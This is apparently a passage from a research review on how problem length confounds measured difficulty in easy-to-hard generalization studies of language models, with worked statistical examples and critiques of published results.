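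Before testing any models, researchers should generate a large sample of problems and check that the full distributions of input and output lengths, not just the averages, match across difficulty levels. They can test this by trying to predict the difficulty level from the token count alone, which should work no better than chance. They should also look for unintended differences, such as the larger digits in sums with carries. In the example above, the shallow problem always refers back to A, which gets further away with each line. Shuffling the lines in both versions would reduce this difference.

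Researchers also need to confirm that the setting changes difficulty. A pilot test with people, or with models outside the main study, can show whether they get the supposedly hard problems wrong more often than the easy ones of the same length. During the main test, the truncation rate for each group will show whether the output cap leaves enough room for complete answers.

Finally, researchers should test every difficulty level at every length, with the same number of problems in each group. This also shows whether length and difficulty interact. With 1,000 problems in each of four groups and accuracy near 50%, the estimated interaction would have a standard error of about 3 points.

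CogniLoad, GSM-Infinite and ChomskyBench tested existing models, so their results don't measure easy-to-hard generalization. Measuring it would require the usual comparison of easy-trained, hard-trained and untrained models, with both lengths in each training set and in the hard test. The hard-trained model would then not have practised on longer problems than the easy-trained model, so such practice could not explain an SGR below 100%.

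### Whether synthetic difficulty resembles real difficulty

The main objection is that generated problems may not be hard in the way research problems are. Research problems are hard to label because of disagreements, systematic mistakes and costs, none of which affect a sum with five carries. Ordinary programs solved the ChomskyBench tasks in less than a millisecond, and every generator described above can supply correct labels at any difficulty. A model could transfer well from shallow to deep calculations and still fail on a proof that needs a new idea.

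Dong and colleagues reply that they made their tasks abstract on purpose, to isolate abilities that more complex tasks also require, such as tracking a changing state. This is a good reason to use generated problems to find causes of failure. If a model trained on easy problems fails on hard ones with the same input and output lengths, length can't be the whole explanation, even if the problems are artificial. But success on such problems would be much weaker evidence that the model can solve research problems, which require other abilities too.

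*Beyond Accuracy* provides some evidence on how far results carry over between tasks. Among 14 open models, accuracy rankings on CogniLoad had a correlation of 0.59 with those on GSM8K, but only 0.33 and 0.35 with those on two other sets of logic problems. These figures are imprecise because there were so few models. Rankings by the number of tokens written per unit of work were more strongly correlated, at 0.71 to 0.77, although the unit of work in this comparison was the output of an efficient successful model. A synthetic test may therefore be a better guide to how much a model writes on other tasks, and so to its risk of truncation, than to which problems it can solve.

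## Matching and adjusting for length in existing datasets

Researchers who use an existing benchmark can't rewrite its problems to equal length, but they can choose which problems to compare. They can compare easy and hard problems within narrow ranges of length, pair each hard problem with an easy one of the same length, or estimate the effect of length with a regression and subtract it. Each method works only if the dataset has some long easy problems and some short hard ones. Researchers must also decide which kind of length to hold fixed, because the wrong choice can remove part of the effect of difficulty or reverse it.

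### Comparing within length bands

Stratification means sorting problems into bands by length, measuring the gap between easy and hard problems in each band, and averaging the gaps:

adjusted gap = Σ w_b × (easy accuracy in band b − hard accuracy in band b)

Here w_b is the weight of band b, and the weights add up to one. In the hypothetical test with 200 easy and 200 hard problems, two bands are enough:

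| | Easy | Hard | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short problems | 128 of 160 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 0 points |
| Long problems | 20 of 40 (50%) | 80 of 160 (50%) | 0 points |
| All problems, unadjusted | 74% | 56% | 18 points |
| Both bands, weighted equally | 65% | 65% | 0 points |

The 18-point gap disappears because the problems compared within each band have the same length. In the version of the test where difficulty lowers accuracy by 10 points at every length, the same calculation reduces the gap from 28 points to 10.

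The weights matter when the gap differs between length bands. Suppose the gap is 30 points for short problems and 38 for long ones. Weighting the bands to match the hard set, which is 80% long, gives an adjusted gap of 36.4 points. Weighting them to match the easy set, which is 20% long, gives 31.6. Both figures are correct, but they describe the effect of difficulty for different mixes of short and long problems.

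Stratification also reduces precision, because the result depends heavily on the 40 short hard problems and the 40 long easy ones. The standard error of the gap rises from 4.7 points to 5.7, so an adjusted gap of zero would still be compatible with a true gap of up to about 11 points in either direction.

Wide bands leave some of the effect of length. If a band covers statements of 20 to 100 words, its easy problems might average 40 words and its hard ones 80. If each doubling of length lowers accuracy by 8 points (roughly the slope Cabrera and colleagues found, if their logarithms are natural), accuracy would be 8 points lower on the hard problems even if difficulty had no effect.

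Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Phase Transitions*, used bands to check whether their measure of logical complexity was only a measure of input size. Their models read a list of premises and decided whether a further statement was true, false or uncertain. The complexity of a problem was

complexity = √(weighted number of logical operators + 2 × number of reasoning steps)

The weights range from 1 for "and" and "or" to 3.5 for "either one or the other, but not both". Problems with more premises tend to be more complex, so Zhang and colleagues compared accuracy among problems with similar numbers of premises:

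| Number of premises | Lowest complexity | Second group | Third group | Highest complexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–5 | 96.8% | 95.3% | 93.1% | 85.4% |
| 14–17 | 77.8% | 66.7% | 61.7% | 49.6% |

Accuracy fell by 11 points in one band and 28 in the other, so the number of premises can't explain the whole effect of complexity. But a premise with more operators usually has more words. For example, "If a cat is fluffy and warm, then it comforts people" is longer than "Moriarty is fluffy". So the text may still have become longer as complexity increased within each band.

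The solutions almost certainly got longer too, because the complexity score includes the number of reasoning steps. Across all problems, the model's output length had a correlation of 0.65 with complexity when the statement was true and 0.62 when it was false. Leaving the steps out of the score hardly weakened its correlation with accuracy (from −0.391 to −0.385), which suggests that the operators matter as well, but problems with more operators may also need more steps. The bands are good evidence that difficulty has an effect beyond the number of premises, but they don't separate that effect from the length of the reasoning.

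*Imag-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for models that make pictures from written instructions, controls text length more closely. Harder instructions tended to be longer, so the researchers selected about 100 at each difficulty level, all between 50 and 77 tokens. Performance on most skills still fell as difficulty rose. Longer written solutions are unlikely to explain the drop, because the models produce pictures. It is uncertain how far this result applies to mathematics, where written reasoning is a large part of the task.

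### Matching problems of equal length

Matching pairs hard problems with easy ones of the same length, discards the unpaired problems, and compares accuracy on the easy and hard problems that remain. The hypothetical test has only 40 short hard problems and 40 long easy ones, so it yields 40 short pairs and 40 long pairs. The model gets 65% of both the easy and the hard problems right, so the gap in accuracy is again zero. But matching discards 240 of the 400 problems, which raises the standard error of the gap to 7.2 points.

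Requiring nearly identical lengths can leave very few examples. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) describes an attempt to match mathematics problems from MATH-500 with factual questions from PopQA. Most of the factual questions were very short, and strict matching left only 20 usable examples. The researchers then matched within length bands, which kept more examples but made the matches less exact.

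In *RESEARCHMATH-14K* (Son, Yi and colleagues, 2026), the same compromise made it possible to compare five datasets. ResearchMath-14K is a collection of 14,056 research-level mathematics problems that AI agents extracted from papers and lists of open questions. Son and colleagues matched its statement lengths with those of four other datasets in bands 25 tokens wide. They ended up with 86 problems from each dataset and a median statement length of 100 tokens in all five. Two models then attempted every problem with a cap of about 128,000 tokens:

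| Dataset | Average output, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Average output, GLM-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResearchMath-14K | 21,439 tokens | 27,747 tokens |
| HLE-Verified | 32,778 tokens | 22,779 tokens |
| AIME | 7,233 tokens | 6,200 tokens |
| AceMath | 2,026 tokens | 2,468 tokens |
| NuminaMath | 1,292 tokens | 1,615 tokens |

Both models wrote about 17 times as much on ResearchMath-14K as on NuminaMath. Statement length is unlikely to explain the difference, because the problems were matched on it. Son and colleagues took the longer outputs as a sign of greater difficulty. Accuracy would have been hard to measure, since ResearchMath-14K lists only 8% of its problems as solved.

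Some evidence supports using output length in this way. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the model reasoned longer about questions that people more often got wrong, with correlations of −0.54 and −0.60 between output length and human accuracy. The questions were about the meaning of sentences, including some that mislead readers at first. In the mathematics comparison, though, the two models' output lengths rank ResearchMath-14K and HLE-Verified in opposite orders of difficulty. More importantly, the comparison uses output length to measure difficulty, so it can't show how difficulty affects accuracy when output length is fixed.

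The matched problems may also differ from the rest of their dataset. Statements in ResearchMath-14K average 1,192 characters, or about 300 tokens at the usual four characters per token. Those in the matched sample have a median length of 100 tokens, so the comparison mainly covers the dataset's shorter problems. Problems that need several paragraphs of definitions probably have little weight in it.

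Matching on length can also change the kinds of problems being compared. A long problem in an easy set may be a simple sum with a story around it, while a short problem in a hard set is more likely to depend on a single unusual idea. The performance gap between such problems can be a sound estimate for the matched sample but a poor guide to the typical hard problem, which is long and has many conditions.

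### Adjusting with a regression

A regression estimates the effects of difficulty and length together, using every problem. In the hypothetical test, where "hard" and "long" are 1 or 0, it gives

accuracy = 80% − 0 × hard − 30 × long

The 30-point coefficient is the effect of length, and the zero coefficient is the effect of difficulty at a fixed length. With real data, researchers would usually enter length as a number and use a logistic curve to keep predictions between 0% and 100%. They can also add the product of difficulty and length, as Qin and colleagues did with reasoning depth.

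A regression will estimate the effect of difficulty even when the dataset has no easy and hard problems of the same length, by extending the trend in accuracy beyond the data. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy problems right at 50 words and 85% at 100 words, and 55% of hard problems right at 400 words. If accuracy falls by 5 points with each doubling of length, the model would get 75% of 400-word easy problems right, so difficulty lowers accuracy by 20 points. If accuracy instead falls by 5 points with every 50 words, it would get 55% right, so difficulty has no effect. Without any easy problems of about 400 words, we can't tell from the data which trend is right.

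Adjusting for length is impossible when easy and hard problems do not overlap in length, as in the published comparisons where Hase and colleagues classed short questions as easy and long ones as hard. Even where the lengths overlap, the longest problems are often scarce. Cabrera and colleagues had few very long statements, which made their estimates at those lengths less certain. They recommend that benchmarks report scores separately by length and that future regressions include a term for each problem's difficulty.

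Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, found a case in which adjusting for length reversed the result. They studied hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes each token. If we treat each list as a point in space, the point moves as the model writes. They measured how direct its path was:

directness = straight-line distance from start to end / length of the path

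Directness is 1 for a straight path and 0 for a path that returns to its start. Length alone usually lowers the score. A point that takes n random steps of equal length typically ends up about √n steps from its start, so its directness is about 1/√n, or 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000.

Gjølbye and colleagues used 500 competitive-programming problems from Codeforces and estimated their difficulty with IRT. Among six models trained to reason at length, the median correlation between directness and difficulty was −0.73, so the paths looked less direct on harder problems. The researchers then fitted this regression for each model:

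directness = β₀ + β₁ × log(output length) + residual

The residual is the part of directness that output length doesn't predict. Its median correlation with difficulty was +0.41, so at a given output length, paths tended to be more direct on harder problems. For models without the reasoning training, the median of the same correlation was close to zero (−0.04).

The reversal depends partly on the form of the correction. Replacing the logarithm with 1/√(output length) ranked the results almost the same way as the original regression, with a correlation of 0.96. That correlation was about zero for a regression on the logarithms of both quantities and −0.62 for length bands. Gjølbye and colleagues found a difference between reasoning models and ordinary ones under all four corrections, but its size varied. The corrected results for the reasoning models were also much weaker on MATH, with a median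 of +0.05. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that the uncorrected correlation was misleading than that +0.41 is the right corrected value. Because it examines a measure of internal processing, it also doesn't show whether length explains a drop in accuracy.

### When the measure of length is noisy

Adjusting for a poor measure of length removes only part of its effect. In the hypothetical test, suppose the researcher puts 20% of the short problems in the long band by mistake, and 20% of the long ones in the short band:

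| | Easy | Hard | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problems in the short band | 78.2% | 65.0% | 13.2 points |
| Problems in the long band | 65.0% | 51.8% | 13.2 points |

Length still explains the entire 18-point gap, but the adjustment removes less than 5 points of it. A researcher who trusted the bands would wrongly attribute the rest to difficulty.

Counting the tokens in a statement involves no such errors, although the count depends on the model. Errors arise when we use the count as a proxy for something else, such as the number of conditions the model has to track. The length of a reference solution is a worse measure, because it depends partly on the author. If models fail on hard problems because the solutions are long, adjusting for the number of words in reference solutions will leave much of that effect in the gap between easy and hard problems.

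### Why statement length and solution length need different treatment

Whether a length is a confounder or a mediator depends on what causes what, and no statistical adjustment can settle it. If an examiner adds stories to problems on advanced topics, as in the earlier example, two paths lead from the topic to the model's accuracy:

- topic → difficulty → accuracy
- topic → statement length → accuracy

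Statement length is a confounder here, so comparing problems with equally long statements removes the effect of length and leaves the effect of difficulty. The statement is also written before the model starts, so the model's success or failure can't have changed it.

Statement length is not always a confounder. In the BBH puzzles about ordering objects, the path is

- number of objects → statement length → accuracy

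and the number of objects is part of the difficulty. Holding statement length fixed would exclude the very change that made the puzzle hard. The padding experiments suggest that the extra words alone do little harm on short mathematics problems, at least for recent models.

Solution length usually lies on a path that starts from difficulty:

- difficulty → number of steps required → accuracy

Adjusting for the number of steps closes this path and so removes a real effect of difficulty. *Applying causal inference to inform early-childhood policy from administrative data* (2023) gives an example from education. If training teachers helps children only by improving how teachers interact with them, comparing children with equally good interactions will show no benefit from the training, even though it worked.

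Difficulty can lower accuracy even when the number of steps is fixed, because the model may fail to find the right idea or each step may be harder to get right.

Solution length is largely, but not entirely, a mediator, because some of it has nothing to do with difficulty. For example, a question might ask for the same simple calculation on 20 sets of numbers. The solution is long, but people wouldn't consider the mathematics hard. If a benchmark happens to put more of these repetitive questions in its hard set, their length is a confounder, and adjusting for it makes sense.

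### Adjusting for what the model wrote

Researchers often have no reliable count of the steps a problem requires, and the length of the model's output is an easy substitute. But wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, as they were on CogniLoad. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports the same pattern for every combination of model and dataset tested. This pattern alone doesn't show whether the models wrote more because the questions were hard or writing more led to errors.

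Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) controlled for difficulty in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* by comparing attempts at the same question. Ten reasoning models answered 300 competition mathematics questions and 198 science questions, 16 times each. The researchers subtracted the average length for each question from the length of each attempt, and did the same with correctness. A question's difficulty is the same across its 16 attempts, so it can't produce a correlation between the remaining differences in length and correctness.

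For most of the models, shorter attempts were more often right. The share of steps that belonged to abandoned lines of reasoning predicted correctness even better. When Feng and colleagues cut these abandoned lines out of incorrect attempts and let the models continue, accuracy rose substantially. Abandoned lines of reasoning therefore make an output longer and its final answer less likely to be right.

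This makes output length a risky variable to hold fixed. Suppose half of a model's attempts include a false start, with these results:

| | No false start | False start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy problems | 2,000 tokens, 90% correct | 4,000 tokens, 50% correct |
| Hard problems | 4,000 tokens, 80% correct | 8,000 tokens, 40% correct |

Difficulty lowers accuracy by 10 points in each column, and overall accuracy is 70% on easy problems and 60% on hard ones. Among outputs of 4,000 tokens, however, the model gets 50% of easy problems and 80% of hard ones right, so hard problems look 30 points easier. This is because the comparison is between easy problems on which the model went wrong and hard problems on which it made steady progress.

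Output length is a collider here, meaning a variable that two others both influence, because difficulty and false starts both increase it. *Regression and Causality* (2020) explains that adjusting for a collider opens a misleading path, whereas adjusting for a confounder blocks one. In an example from *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, adjusting for a collider turns a true effect of 0.20 into an estimate of −0.19.

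The same kind of selection could contribute to the reversal on Codeforces. When an easy programming problem has an unusually long output, the model may have repeated the same reasoning, which would make its path less direct than on a hard problem with the same output length. Gjølbye and colleagues found that the main pattern remained when they analyzed correct and incorrect outputs separately, but a model can repeat itself and still reach the right answer.

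The relationship between output length and accuracy also varies with how often a model solves a question. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compares outputs of different lengths for the same question and reports that length hardly affected accuracy on questions the model nearly always or almost never solved. On the questions in between, accuracy was highest when the output was close to the average length of a correct answer or slightly shorter, and lower when it was much shorter or much longer. A regression that makes a single linear adjustment for length would therefore misrepresent all three groups of questions.

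The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) advises, as a general rule, against adjusting for variables that come after the supposed cause. This rule applies to output length, which is determined after the model receives the problem. Researchers who want to control for the amount of reasoning a problem needs should use a measure that doesn't depend on the attempt they are scoring, such as the smallest number of steps that reaches the answer.

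### Whether to hold solution length fixed

One view is that any fair test of difficulty must hold the number of required steps fixed. On this view, a model that performs each step equally well in hard and easy problems has learned the skills involved, and it scores lower on the hard problems only because they have more steps. The opposing view is that needing many steps is one of the main things that make a problem hard, so a measure that holds the number of steps fixed no longer matches what mathematicians mean by difficulty.

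A worked example shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose easy problems take 3 steps and hard ones take 12, and the model gets 99% of the steps right on easy problems but 97% on hard ones. If its errors are independent, accuracy would be:

| | 3 steps | 12 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy steps (99%) | 97.0% | 88.6% |
| Hard steps (97%) | 91.3% | 69.4% |

The benchmark contains only the 97.0% and 69.4% cells, so the unadjusted gap is about 28 points. The gap is about 6 points with solution length fixed at 3 steps and about 19 with it fixed at 12. Because the adjusted gap depends on the length chosen, a researcher who holds solution length fixed has to say at what length. The benchmark contains no 3-step hard problems or 12-step easy ones, so the researcher would have to estimate both adjusted gaps by extrapolation or find such problems elsewhere.

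Holding a mediator such as solution length fixed gives the remaining effect of difficulty only if no unmeasured factor influences both the mediator and accuracy. Subject could be such a factor. If geometry problems need long solutions and the model is also bad at geometry for another reason, comparing problems of equal solution length will mix the effect of difficulty with that of subject. Comparing problems within each subject would help, but would make every group smaller.

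*A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) argues that researchers must specify the effect they want to estimate and the causal structure before they can decide which variables to adjust for. This resolves much of the dispute, because the two sides are answering different questions. The unadjusted gap matters for deciding whether to rely on a model, and the adjusted gap is more useful for choosing how to train it. It would be a mistake to conclude from a small adjusted gap that the model can handle hard problems.

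| Comparison | Question it answers |
| --- | --- |
| All easy problems with all hard ones | How much worse does the model do on this hard set? |
| Problems with equal statement length | How much worse does it do when the hard problems have no more text? |
| Problems that need equally many steps | Do hard problems cause more failures apart from needing more steps? |
| Outputs of equal length | How often is the model right when it writes this much? |
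| Several attempts at one problem | Does the model do worse when it writes more than usual for that problem? |

Only the comparisons in the first three rows can estimate an effect of difficulty, and each estimates a different effect. Comparing equally long outputs doesn't estimate the effect of making a problem harder, but it is still useful for predicting which answers to trust.

For SGR, the relevant cause is the difficulty of the training data rather than of the test problems. Training can't change the length of the test statements or the number of steps they require, so researchers can safely calculate SGR within bands of either. In the earlier SGR example, this gives 100% for short test problems and 57% for long ones, compared with 63% overall. Demonstration length needs more care because hard training data may help partly through its longer solutions. Researchers can equalize demonstration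 length, as in the four-group experiment, to measure what the harder problems add beyond length. They can leave it unequal to measure what a developer would gain by buying hard data as it normally comes.

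## What published easy-to-hard results show once length is considered

None of the three main studies of easy-to-hard generalization matched problems by length, so an apparent effect of difficulty in any of them could be an effect of length. This is less of a concern for the most precise evidence of transfer, which comes from questions where the model only has to choose among given answers and so can't stop writing too early or run out of tokens. Length is a more plausible explanation for the weaker transfer on GSM8K, where the easy training solutions had two or three steps and the hard test problems needed at least six.

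### Multiple-choice tests without written reasoning

Hase and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Llama-2-70b, a 2023 model, using four datasets. ARC contains US school science questions, and they counted grades 3 to 5 as easy and grade 8 as hard. They took mathematics and science questions from MMLU, with high-school questions as easy and college questions as hard. StrategyQA contains yes/no trivia questions, which they counted as easy if they rely on one or two facts and hard if they rely on four or five. They split the fourth dataset, GSM8K, by the number of solution steps.

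On ARC and MMLU, the model only chose among the options, so output length can't explain its results. Its prompt contained ten example questions with their answers but no worked solutions, so hard examples couldn't have taught it to write more. Hard examples might have given it some practice with longer questions, but the effect is probably small at these lengths.

| Dataset | Written reasoning | Hard test questions | SGR with prompting (95% interval) |
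| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC, split by grade | No | 1,588 | 96% ± 10 |
| MMLU | No | 603 | 97% ± 59 |
| StrategyQA | Yes | 427 | 72% ± 93 |
| GSM8K | Yes | 333 | 79% ± 60 |

The often-quoted range of 70% to 100% covers the estimates but not their uncertainty, and only the ARC estimate is precise. Hase and colleagues call the results statistically significant, but their tests gave p-values of 0.079 for MMLU and StrategyQA, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The intervals are wide partly because SGR is unstable when hard examples add little to accuracy. Across MMLU questions of both levels, ten examples raised accuracy only from 48% to 57%.

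They also tried a larger difficulty gap by showing the model ARC questions and then testing it on college questions. SGR was 74% with 8th-grade examples and 57% with 3rd-grade ones. Because the model again wrote no reasoning, this decline can't come from short solutions or truncation. But if these estimates are as uncertain as the MMLU one above, the 17-point difference could easily be due to chance.

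### The weaker transfer on GSM8K

The two lowest SGR estimates come from the two datasets on which the model wrote out its reasoning. We would expect this if short demonstrations held the model back, but both intervals include 100%, so the pattern is only suggestive.

Fine-tuning gives a stronger hint. Hase and colleagues also trained the model on 160 examples with QLoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added weights. SGR stayed between 70% and 100% on ARC, MMLU and StrategyQA, but transfer was worse on GSM8K. The model may have learned to stop after about three steps, or it may never have learned to keep track of six or more quantities. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it uses a length to measure difficulty.

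Results on the full GSM8K test set also fit both explanations. Easy examples in the prompt worked about as well overall as hard ones, with an SGR of 98% ± 39, because they worked better on easy and medium problems. The model did best when the examples had roughly as many steps as the test problems.

Truncation is a less likely cause. Hase and colleagues say in an appendix that they chose a 300-token cap because it was the smallest that didn't reduce accuracy on hard test questions. They don't report how many outputs hit the cap in each version of the experiment. But if the cap cut off more outputs after hard examples than after easy ones, it would have raised SGR, not lowered it.

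The result without labels makes the GSM8K score even harder to interpret. Llama-2-70b solved 4.8% of GSM8K problems overall when given only a template asking it to think step by step, and 56.2% when given eight worked examples. Eight examples can't have taught the model arithmetic, so most of the gain probably came from showing it how to lay out its working and state an answer, which easy examples can do as well as hard ones.

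If examples help mainly by showing the format, SGR can look high even when easy examples teach little about hard problems. On the hard GSM8K problems, accuracy was about 24% with easy examples and 28% with hard ones. Suppose the model gets 7% without any examples. SGR is then 17/21, or 81%. Now suppose that a few trivial sums, laid out in the right format, would raise accuracy to 20%. From that baseline, easy examples recover 4 of 8 points, or 50%. Hase and colleagues tested trivial examples on MMLU and StrategyQA and found that format alone didn't explain the results. They didn't run this check on GSM8K, where the gain from examples was largest.

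### Solvers trained on easier competition problems

Sun and colleagues trained Llemma, a mathematics model with 7 or 34 billion parameters, on MATH problems at levels 1 to 3 and tested it on all five levels. The demonstrations came from two collections of model-written solutions, PRM800K (written by GPT-4) and MetaMath (written by ChatGPT). For the smaller model, they also report what happened after training only on the hard levels. These are its accuracies on test problems at levels 4 and 5:

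| Training problems | PRM800K solutions | MetaMath solutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Levels 1–3 | 12.2% | 14.9% |
| Levels 4–5 | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| All levels | 9.9% | 13.7% |

The percentages imply a test of 262 hard problems. The model trained on easy PRM800K problems solved 32 of them, and the one trained on hard problems solved 34. With MetaMath, the counts were 39 and 40. These differences leave almost no shortfall that short demonstrations could explain, although with so few correct answers the test could have missed a true difference of 5 percentage points.

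Length limits on the training text may have helped keep the results close. Sun and colleagues capped the PRM800K demonstrations at 768 tokens and the MetaMath demonstrations used with the smaller model at 1,024. If some solutions to hard problems exceeded these limits, the hard-trained model would have lost part of its training material.

The gap in accuracy between easy and hard test problems was much larger than the difference between training sets. After training on the easy MetaMath problems, the model solved 44.1% of the test problems at levels 1 to 3 and 14.9% of those at levels 4 and 5. After training on every level, it solved 51.7% and 13.7%. Adding solutions to hard problems didn't narrow the gap, so a lack of long demonstrations was probably not its main cause. The hard problems may have needed more steps or harder reasoning, and the experiment doesn't show which.

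### Whether judging depends less on length than writing

Sun and colleagues trained reward models, which score solutions, on solutions to easy problems. A process reward model estimates whether each step is correct, while an outcome reward model gives one score for the whole solution. They then had a solver write many solutions to each test problem and chose the answer whose solutions had the highest total score. This beat ordinary majority voting, especially on hard problems, which led to their main conclusion that models that judge solutions transfer from easy to hard problems better than models that write them.

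Part of this advantage could come from length. A solver has to decide when to stop, an output cap can cut off its answer, and a mistake in its third step becomes part of the text it reads when writing the fourth. A judge that reads a finished solution and assigns a number to each step avoids all three problems.

But solution length can still affect results with a process reward model, because the step scores have to be combined. Sun and colleagues multiplied them to weight each solution's vote. If every correct step scores 0.98, a correct solution with 25 steps scores 0.98^25, or 0.60. A wrong solution with five steps, four scoring 0.98 and the faulty one 0.70, scores 0.65 and gets more weight. If all the solutions to a problem had 25 steps, multiplication would lower every score but leave the order unchanged, so the harm arises when correct solutions are longer than wrong ones.

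When they picked a single best solution instead, they scored each solution by its lowest step score. In the example, this ranks the correct solution first, at 0.98 against 0.70. But a long correct solution has more steps that the judge could score very low by mistake. If each correct step has a 2% chance of this, it happens at least once in about 10% of correct five-step solutions and 40% of correct 25-step ones.

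A judge also can't choose a solution that the solver never wrote. If training on easy problems makes a solver stop after five steps, and a problem needs twelve, every candidate will be wrong however good the judge is. Better results from voting therefore show that the judge is useful, but voting doesn't remove the solver's length limits.

Sun and colleagues also used the reward models as the source of reward in reinforcement learning, which gave weaker evidence of transfer to hard problems. With PRM800K, overall accuracy rose from 19.8% to 29.4%, or 48 more correct answers out of 500. Only 7 of those 48 were on hard problems, as were 3 of the 26 gained with MetaMath. Gains this small could be chance. Reinforcement learning with known answers to the hard problems did worse still. With PRM800K, it produced a model that solved 9.2% of hard test problems, compared with 14.1% for a model trained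 the same way on easy ones. This doesn't show that easy problems contain everything the hard ones require, because a solver that rarely succeeds gets few rewards to learn from.

### Reward models on longer solutions

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models directly on longer solutions. It compared four kinds on MMLU-Pro questions from 14 subjects. Two judged each step and two judged the whole solution. Within each pair, one gave a score immediately and the other wrote out its checking first.

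They sorted the solutions into eight groups by number of steps, from one or two steps up to between 14 and 162. As solutions got longer, both step-by-step judges got considerably worse compared with the judges of whole solutions. They also measured how much each judge improved on majority voting in each subject. For the step-by-step judge that wrote out its checking, the improvement tended to be smaller in subjects with longer solutions (correlation −0.61). For the two whole-solution judges, it tended to be larger (correlations 0.32 and 0.40). These correlations are rough because there were only 14 subjects.

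Longer solutions probably belonged to harder questions, so difficulty could explain the decline. The comparison between judges is more informative because all four scored the same solutions. Difficulty could explain the difference between judges only if it harmed step-by-step judging more than whole-solution judging. That is possible because a language model supplied the step labels for training and may have labeled hard material less reliably.

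Lee and colleagues give two reasons why length itself would matter. One is that errors in the step scores accumulate. Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the expected squared error in the logarithm of a step-by-step judge's score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. For a judge of whole solutions, the bound on this error doesn't depend on length.

The other reason is that long solutions often contain a mistake that the solver later corrects. In a set of mathematics solutions in which people had labeled each step, 15.3% had a wrong step but a correct final answer, and step-by-step judges did particularly badly on these. These judges are trained on the assumption that every step after the first mistake is also wrong.

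The judges may also have had too little practice with long solutions. To train the judges that write out their checking, Lee and colleagues kept only checks that agreed with the known labels. Long solutions often failed this filter for the step-by-step judge, so the solutions in its training set were shorter than those in the test set. The subjects with the largest length mismatch tended to show the least improvement, with a correlation of −0.63. The cause remains uncertain. The correlation suggests that the judge failed to generalize to longer solutions, but performance didn't improve when they relaxed the filter or improved the labels, even though more training examples survived.

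Step-by-step judges did better in mathematics, where solutions were shorter and people had labelled the steps. They generally beat whole-solution judges when both gave scores immediately. Sun and colleagues worked under similar conditions, so the newer results don't contradict theirs, but the newer results make it doubtful that the advantage would hold for current reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens and often correct themselves.

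*ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) provides less clear evidence for the same conclusion. It reports that a 72-billion-parameter process reward model gave heavily overlapping scores to long reasoning from two different models on the same 1,000 problems. The reward model may have been poor at telling the two sets of reasoning apart, or they may have been about equally good.

*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) compares a judge that reasons before giving its verdict with one that scores steps immediately, and finds that the reasoning judge helps more on harder problems from MATH-500 and a set of graduate physics questions. However, writing out the reasoning takes more computation, and the judge's own output can now run too long or stop too soon. None of these studies trained a judge on short, easy solutions and then varied length and difficulty separately in the test.

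### Training on one difficulty level at a time

Kordi and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion than the other two groups. For each of six datasets, they fine-tuned seven Qwen and Llama models on one of ten IRT difficulty bins at a time. Fine-tuning improved performance most on neighbouring bins, and sometimes reduced it when the gap in difficulty was large.

The results differed between datasets. On MMLU-Pro, training on the easiest bin helped on nearby bins, but the benefit faded quickly from about the middle of the range. On BBH, training on the hardest bins lowered accuracy on easy questions. On GSM8K, the Qwen models showed moderate transfer and the Llama models little. On ARC, training hardly changed accuracy in any bin.

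Kordi and colleagues report no control for length and don't give the length of the training responses in each bin. Their printed examples suggest that these responses were worked solutions for GSM8K and MATH, but a letter or a few words for ARC, BBH, MMLU-Pro and MuSR.

Solution length in the training data is unlikely to explain the overall pattern of transfer. If short demonstrations were the main reason for poor transfer, the datasets with worked solutions should have the worst results. In the published descriptions, however, GSM8K, which has worked solutions, showed some of the better transfer. Gains faded on MMLU-Pro as the difficulty gap between training and test questions grew, even though the correct response was a single letter at every difficulty.

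Statement length could have contributed to the BBH results, and the mix of tasks probably did too. If the easiest bin contains mostly one-line logical expressions and the hardest mostly long puzzles, training on one bin and testing on the other changes the task as well as the difficulty.

The MATH demonstrations may introduce a different bias. Training on the solutions supplied with the dataset, or on final answers alone, made every model worse. Kordi and colleagues therefore sampled solutions from a Qwen and a Llama model and used the correct ones as replacements. A problem with no correct sample presumably kept its original human solution, and such problems would be concentrated in the hardest bins. The hard training sets may thus have contained more of the terse solutions that had already proved harmful, which would make hard problems look like worse training data than they are.

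The same episode may explain why some models scored lower after training than before. An instruction-tuned model may normally reason before it answers, and training on bare answers can teach it to skip the reasoning. If the evaluation let the models write freely, this could also have happened on the datasets with one-letter responses. Accuracy would then have fallen because the models wrote less, even if they had lost no knowledge.

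The 256-token cap could distort the changes in either direction. Suppose an untrained model could solve 50% of the problems in a bin, but the cap cuts off enough correct solutions to reduce its score to 30%. If training on brief solutions lowers its true ability to 45% but keeps every output under the cap, its score rises by 15 points. If training on long solutions instead raises its true ability to 55%, but the cap now cuts off enough correct solutions to remove 30 points, its score falls by 5 points to 25%. Reporting truncation rates for each pair of training and test bins would show whether this kind of distortion occurred.

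Small bins add noise. GSM8K and MATH have about 132 problems per bin, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 4 points. MuSR has only about 76 problems per bin. Kordi and colleagues left two other datasets out of their main results because the models had learned little from bins of fewer than 55 examples. The general decline with distance appears across several models and datasets, which makes it more credible than any single result.

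### Why the studies disagree

On ARC, Hase and colleagues found an SGR of 96%, while Kordi and colleagues found almost no benefit from training. These results can both be true because SGR compares the gain from easy training with the gain from hard training. If each adds 1 point on a hard test, SGR is 100%, but the benefit is barely visible. Hase and colleagues' Llama-2-70b also had more to gain from examples because it was a base model, whereas the Qwen and Llama models in the newer study had already been trained to follow instructions.

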